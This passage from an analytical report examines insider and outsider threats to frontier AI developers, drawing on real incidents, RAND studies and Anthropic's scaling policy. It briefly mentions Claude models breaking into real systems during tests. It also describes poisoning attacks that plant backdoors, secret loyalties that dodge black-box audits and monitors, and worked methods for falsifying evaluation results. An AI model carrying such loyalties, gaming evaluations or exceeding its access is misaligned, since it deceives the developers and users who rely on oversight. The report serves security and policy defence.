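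Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer and resigned. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his company. Google searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. Security video showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, which made him appear to be at work in the United States.

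In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such proof but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

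On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. News reports differ on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

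Prosecutors presented Ding as close to a recruited insider, but the judge thought he was mostly working for himself. The judge also considered him a feeble thief, yet his employer, which sells security services, did not notice his theft for 19 months.

### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024, saying he had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The company claims that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). No ruling appears to be public, so the details remain allegations.

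An anonymous GitHub page, apparently by members of the same team, alleged that the intern had hidden malicious code in model checkpoints, so that the code ran when colleagues loaded them, and had killed training jobs at random. It also alleged that he had attended the meetings where colleagues tried to diagnose the problems, and had adjusted his code based on what he heard. ByteDance has not confirmed these allegations. According to TechNode, the company said that no commercial projects were affected, and that online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars were exaggerated.

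If the anonymous account is right, the sabotage lasted because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so engineers look for a bug first. The team was also allegedly sharing its ideas with the person responsible.

At Elon Musk's company xAI, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. A system prompt is about a page of text from the developer that the model reads before every conversation. Editing it is much easier than altering the model's weights, and the change affects every user at once.

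In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had recently arrived from OpenAI and had added it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change.

Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again, this time so that it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to keep staff on watch around the clock.

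xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change, and outsiders have only the company's word that nobody senior had approved it. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa himself, which made some observers sceptical. On xAI's own account, however, one person could change what Grok told the public without a second person's consent, and could still do so three months after the first incident.

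### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access so they could strengthen their own defences first.

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, drawing on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg relied on one source, whose account it checked against screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE,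 2026). The source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic gave its own account in a risk report that August, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tip led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers write and rate examples for training. The contractors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. It said the contractors had not reached model weights, customer data or its core networks.

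The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the month, the vendors and the two weeks of access all match. If so, the incident combined stolen information from outside with an insider's legitimate access, and a security budget aimed only at hackers or only at staff would not have covered it.

The contractors could use the model but did not obtain a copy of it, so Anthropic could end the incident quickly. They could still have done harm before then, because the model was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered such harm unlikely and worried more about distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers.

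The same risk report disclosed a larger problem with vendors. For eleven months, roughly 50,000 people at vendors had been able to use Anthropic's models without the biological filters, because someone had applied a setting meant for internal use. The setting also turned off logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of them.

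Even very good vetting would not be enough with 50,000 people. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning against the company, an average of five will do so each year, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. Few of these workers could do anything as serious as copying weights, but a company that gives so many people access has to assume that some will abuse it.

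### A recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes their complaint, according to which OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its own AI models to identify the device.

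Prosecutors say that security cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. They also allege that he had used a company productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacity and calendars, and had asked a chatbot about building a recorder. They say he went back into the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later.

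Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to CNBC reporting cited in RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026). No court has tested the evidence. The charge covers only the recording, so prosecutors do not have to show that he was spying for a government or a competitor. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

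If the allegations are true, the case is more like Ana Montes's than Snowden's. Limiting how much data can leave a company's servers would not stop someone from hiding a recorder behind a television, and an hour of recorded conversation between executives could reveal which research methods had worked. An outsider could have planted the same device, but would first have needed to get into the building and have a good idea of which room to choose.

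### Two intrusions from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said his security concerns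 were not the reason.

The second intrusion happened at Anthropic and became public in October 2026. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models.

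According to eSecurity Planet's report that month, Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed the standards for security research. Both companies agree that the route ran through another company's software, much as the Mythos contractors had come in through a vendor's platform. People chose the target in this case, unlike in the incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, where Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

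Both intrusions reached office systems, where thousands of employees need to read and write every day. Companies can isolate the machines that hold model weights much more strictly than they can isolate office systems or the conversations in which researchers explain their methods to each other.

### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no company, court or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's closed weights. A theft may still have happened, because a developer might not have noticed it or might have told only the authorities.

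In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the weights of its image model soon appeared online. NovelAI had built that model on one that was already public, so the thieves gained a useful product but no frontier capability.

In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public message board. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on a public website. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model.

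Only the NovelAI leak required a break-in. Mistral's leak came from someone at a customer that had permission to hold the weights, and Meta's probably came from an approved researcher. Both companies had given out copies of their weights, which developers of closed models avoid doing.

Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The alleged method is distillation, which needs only a large number of the model's answers. Developers are making distillation harder by hiding a model's full reasoning and checking who their customers are. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that these defenses make stealing the weights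 more attractive by comparison.

| Case | Who, and with what access | Asset | Theft or tampering | How it came to light | Time to discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Engineer with access to the files; convicted | Chip and data-centre designs | Theft | New uploads, then an investor event | 19 months | About $190,000 in restitution |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern on the project; dismissed and sued | Training runs | Tampering (alleged) | Company investigation | About two months | Disrupted research; $1.1 million claimed |
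| xAI, February 2025 | Employee who could edit the prompt | Grok's instructions | Tampering | Users read the prompt | Days | Slanted answers |
| xAI, May 2025 | Unnamed, apparently an employee | Grok's instructions | Tampering | Users saw odd answers | Hours | Unprompted political claims |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Vendors' contractors | Use of Mythos Preview | Unauthorised use | Outside tip | About two weeks | None known |
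| OpenAI, September 2026 | Engineer with access to the building; pleaded not guilty | Executives' conversations | Theft (alleged attempt) | Staff found the device | About two days | None known |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hacker | Staff forum | Theft | Unclear | Unclear; public over a year later | Design details taken |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral's researchers, using AI agents | Business systems | Unauthorised access | Cathedral's own account | Unclear; entry took under 12 hours | Some customer details exposed |
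| NovelAI, 2022 | Hackers | Weights and code | Theft | Files appeared online | About a day | Weights public for good |
| Meta, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | LLaMA weights | Leak | Files appeared online | About a week | Weights public for good |
| Mistral, 2024 | Employee of a customer | Weights of an older model | Leak | Files appeared online | Unclear | Weights public for good |

### What so few cases can show

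The table contains more insider cases than outsider cases, but that ratio is very weak evidence of how common each threat is. The table includes only cases that a prosecutor, a reporter, a user or the company made public, and these are not a random sample. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion quiet for more than a year, and it became public only because people inside the company talked to a journalist.

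Deciding which cases to include also takes some judgement. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files about Grok before leaving for OpenAI. Companies in every industry bring suits like this, and counting them all would add many more insiders to the table. An employer's word is also not enough to classify a case. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this.

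The cases are better evidence of what is possible. Staff and contractors at AI companies have misused their access, and some tampered with systems as well as stealing information. Most needed little skill. For example, Ding used a notes application, and a single employee made one of the Grok changes by editing text.

Known incidents provide much less evidence about subtle tampering. The problems at ByteDance and with Grok were easy to notice, because training runs failed at ByteDance and Grok gave strange answers in front of millions of people. Neither case involved a backdoor in a finished model. Backdoors stay hidden until triggered, so the fact that no employee is known to have planted one is weak evidence that none has.

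The absence of confirmed weight thefts is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five leading developers have each held weights worth stealing for four years, a total of 20 developer-years, without a confirmed theft. If the chance of a theft were 14 per cent per developer per year, the chance of no thefts in 20 developer-years would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 14 per cent per developer, and only if every theft becomes public. If half of thefts stay secret, it rules out only risks above about 28 per cent.

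## What can staff do to a model that intruders cannot?

Staff have a large advantage over intruders in some attacks and almost none in others. Too few cases are known at AI companies to show who would find it easier to steal or corrupt a model, so this comparison is based on the access, knowledge and time each attacker would need, and on their risk of being caught.

### Stealing the weights

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. It found real cases of most of them in other settings, and included the rest because its experts considered them real or likely.

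| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the company has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in its encryption |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
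| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds the company's data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The five human intelligence routes are bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, putting financial or legal pressure on the company, and getting its leaders to approve access. Tricking staff and going through vendors also depend on people, bringing the total to seven of the 38 routes.

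That count understates the advantage of being an insider. Most of the 15 routes in the first four categories are ways of getting access that a well-placed employee already has. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many of the human intelligence routes were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, including in many of the other categories.

The difference between staff and intruders is clearest when machines are cut off from the internet. Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz, and they attacked five suppliers beforehand. A mechanic who already worked there would not have needed that preparation.

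Insiders lose much of their advantage when they have to get a model's weights out of the company. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours of continuous traffic, whether the sender is an employee or a hacker. A company can also let researchers run and study a model through an interface that never gives them a copy. A researcher who wants the weights then has to break in too, though from a better starting point than a stranger.

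An outsider can try to recruit one of the few people who can copy the model file. RAND notes that recruiters can lie about whom they work for and what they want. They can tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that they want openness, or tell one who worries about AI that they want to slow it down. An employee who would never knowingly help a foreign government might still be tricked into doing so, so a company cannot rely on its staff's patriotism.

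The two kinds of attacker also face different risks. A hacker abroad can try many times, and the police can rarely arrest them even after identifying them. An employee lives within reach of the police. Access logs record employees by name, and if only 20 people can copy the weights, investigators start with 20 suspects. But an employee also has legitimate reasons to use the system, which is partly why Google took 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads.

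### Taking know-how

Staff have their largest advantage over intruders when the target is know-how. In a study RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes by which an attacker could learn a developer's methods. Most carry over from the earlier list, but six are new. Three of the new routes are surveillance from outside the office, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Two involve people who know the methods, either former employees or current ones who reveal them in conversation. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model leaks methods.

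The new routes matter because a method can be much smaller than a model's weights. A page of text takes up about three kilobytes, so the two terabytes of weights in the earlier example equal nearly 700 million pages. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the transformer, the design used by almost all large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some know-how is bulkier, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code and is unlikely to leak through conversation.

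Staff also know which methods work. A hacker who copies a company's entire document store still has to find the few important experiments among thousands. A researcher on the team already knows which ones they are and what the team tried without success, which can save a competitor months. Some methods stay valuable for only a few weeks before others discover them, so they can lose most of their value while an outsider is still sorting through documents.

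AI tools may narrow this gap. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal a secret project to an employee who has no right to see it. A hacker who has taken over that employee's account could ask the assistant the same questions.

The experts rated human routes as their highest concern and considered them highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Much of their concern was about carelessness, such as an employee saying too much in a conference talk. The ratings are the opinions of 20 people, not a count of incidents. Ten of them met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. Each gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted into scores. The ratings do fit the case of Ana Montes, who memorised the secrets she passed on.

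### Poisoning the training data

Outsiders can poison pre-training data through the public web, as Pliny the Liberator did with DeepSeek R1. Until recently, researchers assumed an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make larger models harder to poison, since they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models were trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset. These were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then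 produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, as previously assumed, they would need about 600 times as much poisoned text.

A reviewer would be very unlikely to find so few documents by chance. If the documents in that dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250. Automated filters can scan every document, but they need a way to distinguish these 250 from the rest.

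The experiment falls well short of showing that a poisoned dataset would lead to a compromised product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive a company's post-training before release, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than, say, writing insecure code only for one customer. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them takes some extrapolation.

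An outsider has little control over what happens to the poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know whether a document will get through the company's filters, end up in the training set or have the intended effect. An outsider might do better with inside knowledge. In their fictional scenario set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal several engineers' credentials to learn how the company filters its data, which makes the poison they place on the public web effective.

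Tampering with the private data used in post-training usually takes inside access, although some companies also train on users' ratings of a model's answers, which outsiders can submit. Staff can see the whole process, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check the private data less carefully than text from the web because they expect attacks from outsiders.

A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor at this stage too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

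The people best placed to add such examples may not be employees. Developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those firms, although researchers have studied this much less than the poisoning of public websites. Someone who writes training examples for a vendor needs no access to the developer's network, because the examples arrive in the vendor's normal deliveries. The developer may not even know that person's name.

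### Building a secret loyalty

A backdoor of this kind links one trigger to one behaviour, but a secret loyalty can be much more flexible. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how loyalties vary in the range of situations that activate them and in how far the model chooses its own actions. They range from a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response to a model that is always looking for ways to help its hidden beneficiary and decides for itself what to do.

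*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, names AI company executives and hostile states as possible beneficiaries of such loyalties. It also reports that one widely used frontier model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior alone does not show that anyone planted a loyalty in the model.

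Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a secret loyalty into AI models to test whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, at sizes of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. They were meant to do this only with users whose extreme views already leaned toward such acts, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise.

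All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to bring it out. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1 per cent where the user's views favoured a different politician.

The auditors could talk to the models but could not look inside them, which is called black-box auditing. Lamerton and Roger tried five kinds of questioning and gave the auditors different amounts of information. The auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what sort of conversation would bring it out. Once they knew which politician the model served, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most techniques did worse.

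An automated auditing program also failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had the full details. Even then the results were confusing, because ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest model did so in 70 per cent of audits before loyalty training and in 40 per cent afterwards.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on the poisoned conversations mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. They then had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how worrying each one was.

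| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations in which the loyalty appeared when it should | Top-rated conversations that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a full check would work well. If a third of the top-rated conversations in a large dataset were poisoned, a person who read ten at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing the problem. The monitor may do worse against a more skilful attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

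The loyalty also took far more training data than a simple backdoor. It needed about 60,000 conversations, whereas Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach the same 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how hard a secret loyalty would be to plant. An employee could perhaps slip a few hundred examples into a private dataset, but tens of thousands would be hard to explain unless the employee ran the project. An outsider could put that many documents on the web, but Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoned web pages could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

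Both results could change. The Qwen models were small by frontier standards, and their loyalty was less reliable in conversations unlike those in their training data. A well-funded attacker could probably do better. The auditors did not try methods that examine a model's internal workings, though such methods have detected some simpler backdoors.

### Replacing the finished weights

An attacker could replace the company's finished model with a doctored one without tampering with its training. Eddie Tipton's altered file reached the Wisconsin lottery machines in a similar way.

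A convincing replacement has to perform like the original, so an outsider would normally have to steal the weights, alter them and then break in again to put them back. Some employees already have the access to read the weights, alter them on the company's chips and write the new version to where the company stores them. Few people should have all three kinds of access, but an engineer who manages the release of new models might.

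Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign their checkpoints so that a replacement does not go unnoticed. Signing adds a secret key to the cryptographic hash:

1. At the end of each training stage, a computer calculates the hash of the checkpoint.
2. A separate signing system combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature.
3. Before the next stage, and again before release, another computer recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature.
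4. If someone has replaced the file, the hash no longer fits the signature and the check fails. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot make a valid signature for the new file.

Signing works equally well against hackers and staff, except staff who control the signing system. Like a hash, a signature cannot reveal changes made before it was created, so a model trained on poisoned data would get a valid signature, as SolarWinds' corrupted update did.

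Random damage to the weights is easier to notice. Developers regularly record how well a model predicts text during training, and Banerjee and Aarne expect crude changes, such as setting many of the weights to zero, to cause a sudden drop in this measure.

### Falsifying an evaluation

Someone who wants a dangerous model released may only need to change what executives believe about it, not the model itself. An evaluation has four steps, and different people usually work on each.

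| Step | Who does it | How the result could be falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Evaluation researchers; managers who set the threshold | Leaving out tasks the model does well |
| Running them | Researchers and engineers | Testing the wrong version, or giving the model too few attempts |
| Scoring the answers | Grading software, human experts | Changing the marking rules or the borderline marks |
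| Reporting the result | Team leaders, executives | Omitting a result or burying it in an average |

Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that completes at least 20 per cent of a set of 200 dangerous tasks. A new model completes 44 of them, or 22 per cent.

- **Choosing:** if someone drops ten of the completed tasks as "faulty", the score becomes 34 out of 190, or 18 per cent.
- **Scoring:** if someone marks five borderline successes as failures, it becomes 39 out of 200, or 19.5 per cent.
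- **Reporting:** if an earlier version scored 14 per cent, someone can report the average of the two versions, which is 18 per cent.

How a test is run can matter even more. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 40 per cent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. Two researchers, one allowing a single attempt and the other allowing ten, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both describing their methods truthfully.

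Each of these decisions can also be honest, because some tasks really are faulty and experts disagree about borderline answers. This makes deliberate falsification hard to prove. It is also easier for an insider, since a member of the evaluation team would only have to make a few questionable decisions in the course of ordinary work, while an outsider would have to break into the right system, understand which number mattered, and change it and the records supporting it before the executives met.

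The best-documented precedent is Volkswagen, which from 2009 sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The cars passed the laboratory test, so nobody had to forge a result, and repeating the test would have produced the same answer. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. It later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over its 2.0-litre diesels, and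 in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

The Volkswagen engineers wanted to sell cars that could not meet the rules at an acceptable cost, and were not trying to harm their employer. Staff at an AI developer could have a similar motive if a bad result would delay a valuable product, and their managers might prefer not to ask questions. A security team that looks only for disloyal employees would miss such staff.

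Outsiders would also find it harder to catch an AI developer. The West Virginia researchers could test the cars without Volkswagen's help because the cars were already on sale. Outsiders can test a released model through the public service, but unless the company gives them access, they cannot test a model before release or one used only internally.

### Who is most likely to tamper?

The attacks compare roughly as follows:

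| Target | What an outsider needs | What an insider needs | What could expose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (theft) | A series of break-ins, or an accomplice | Permission to copy the raw file | A very large transfer |
| Know-how (theft) | Access to files or conversations, and time to find what matters | Normal work on the project | Often only its use by a competitor |
| Pre-training data | A public website and some luck | Access to datasets or filters | Filters, or tests of the model |
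| Post-training data | A stolen account or an accomplice | A part in writing or approving examples | A check of the examples |
| Finished weights (replacement) | A doctored model and control of the company's storage | The same, though the job may provide much of it | A failed signature check |
| Evaluations | A stolen account and close knowledge of the process | A part in any of the four steps | A repeat by different people and methods |

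The table describes how hard each attack would be, but not who would want to try it. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranked the groups that might tamper with a frontier model. They considered states the most likely and insiders "moderately likely". They also rated terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. They doubted that AI models themselves were yet capable of it, and left out ordinary criminals because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better.

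States come first because they have strong motives, large budgets and experience of similar operations, such as the Triton malware attack on industrial control systems. The main restraint on states is the risk of diplomatic trouble or retaliation if they are caught. Insiders have better access and know the company's systems, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prison to deter some of them.

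One reason to doubt that states should rank above insiders is that the two groups overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A state that wanted to alter post-training data or an evaluation would usually need to recruit an insider or steal an employee's account.

The public record also points towards insiders. The tampering at xAI apparently came from employees, and ByteDance blames an intern for sabotaging its training runs. No case of a state tampering with a frontier model has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence because states are good at keeping secrets. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

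The legal deterrent may also be weaker than the ranking implies. US economic espionage law clearly covers an employee who works for a foreign government. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Banerjee and Aarne say that, as far as they know, no court has decided whether that act applies to an employee who corrupts a model using access the company granted.

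A single rating for all insiders also hides large differences between them. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the people who would investigate them. A chief executive might also have more to gain than any junior employee from a powerful model with a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Enron and Theranos, whose leaders or staff deceived regulators, investors or customers. Those cases are good evidence that people inside a company will falsify results, but weaker evidence that an executive would plant a hidden loyalty in a product.

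States probably have the strongest motive to tamper with a frontier model. But "most likely" and "moderately likely" are judgements without numbers, so a security chief cannot use them to work out whether the threat from states is twice or ten times as large as the threat from insiders. A state would also find most of these attacks, other than poisoning public data, much easier with help from someone on the staff.

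## What do AI developers and laws now promise?

Staff who can already access the systems that hold a model are the best placed to steal or alter it. Anthropic has explained its position on these staff in more detail than most developers, and it does not promise to stop them. Other developers mostly make no commitment either way. The new AI laws require companies to describe their defences against insiders but do not set a standard for those defences.

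### Anthropic's definition of an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework that calls for stronger safeguards for more capable models. The 2025 versions required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons or other weapons of that kind. ASL-3 included a standard for protecting model weights from theft.

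Until May 2025, the only insiders whom Anthropic explicitly excluded from that standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May it widened the exclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, next to criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. But a footnote divides insiders into two groups:

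- **Basic insider risk** comes from people without "persistent or time-limited access" to the systems that handle a model's weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from an insider with "persistent access" to those systems, or one who "can request time-limited access".

ASL-3 covers only the basic group. Anthropic also excluded states that specifically target it, for example by compromising an insider.

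"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill. A brilliant programmer who has no way to get access to those systems counts as a basic risk, and a new engineer who can request an hour's access counts as a sophisticated one. The definitions overlap, because someone who could request access but has not done so fits both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company gave its reasons. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that employees did not change the risk much because relatively few of them could steal a model.

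The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about numbers is weaker. One thief can give a model to everyone, as happened when someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online.

In version 2.2, Anthropic also said it expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. This is one of the few public figures on the size of a developer's security effort. Anthropic did not say how many of these employees would work on insider threats.

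### A recommendation that includes the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It contains a far stricter standard for insiders, but only as a recommendation to the industry. The standard applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

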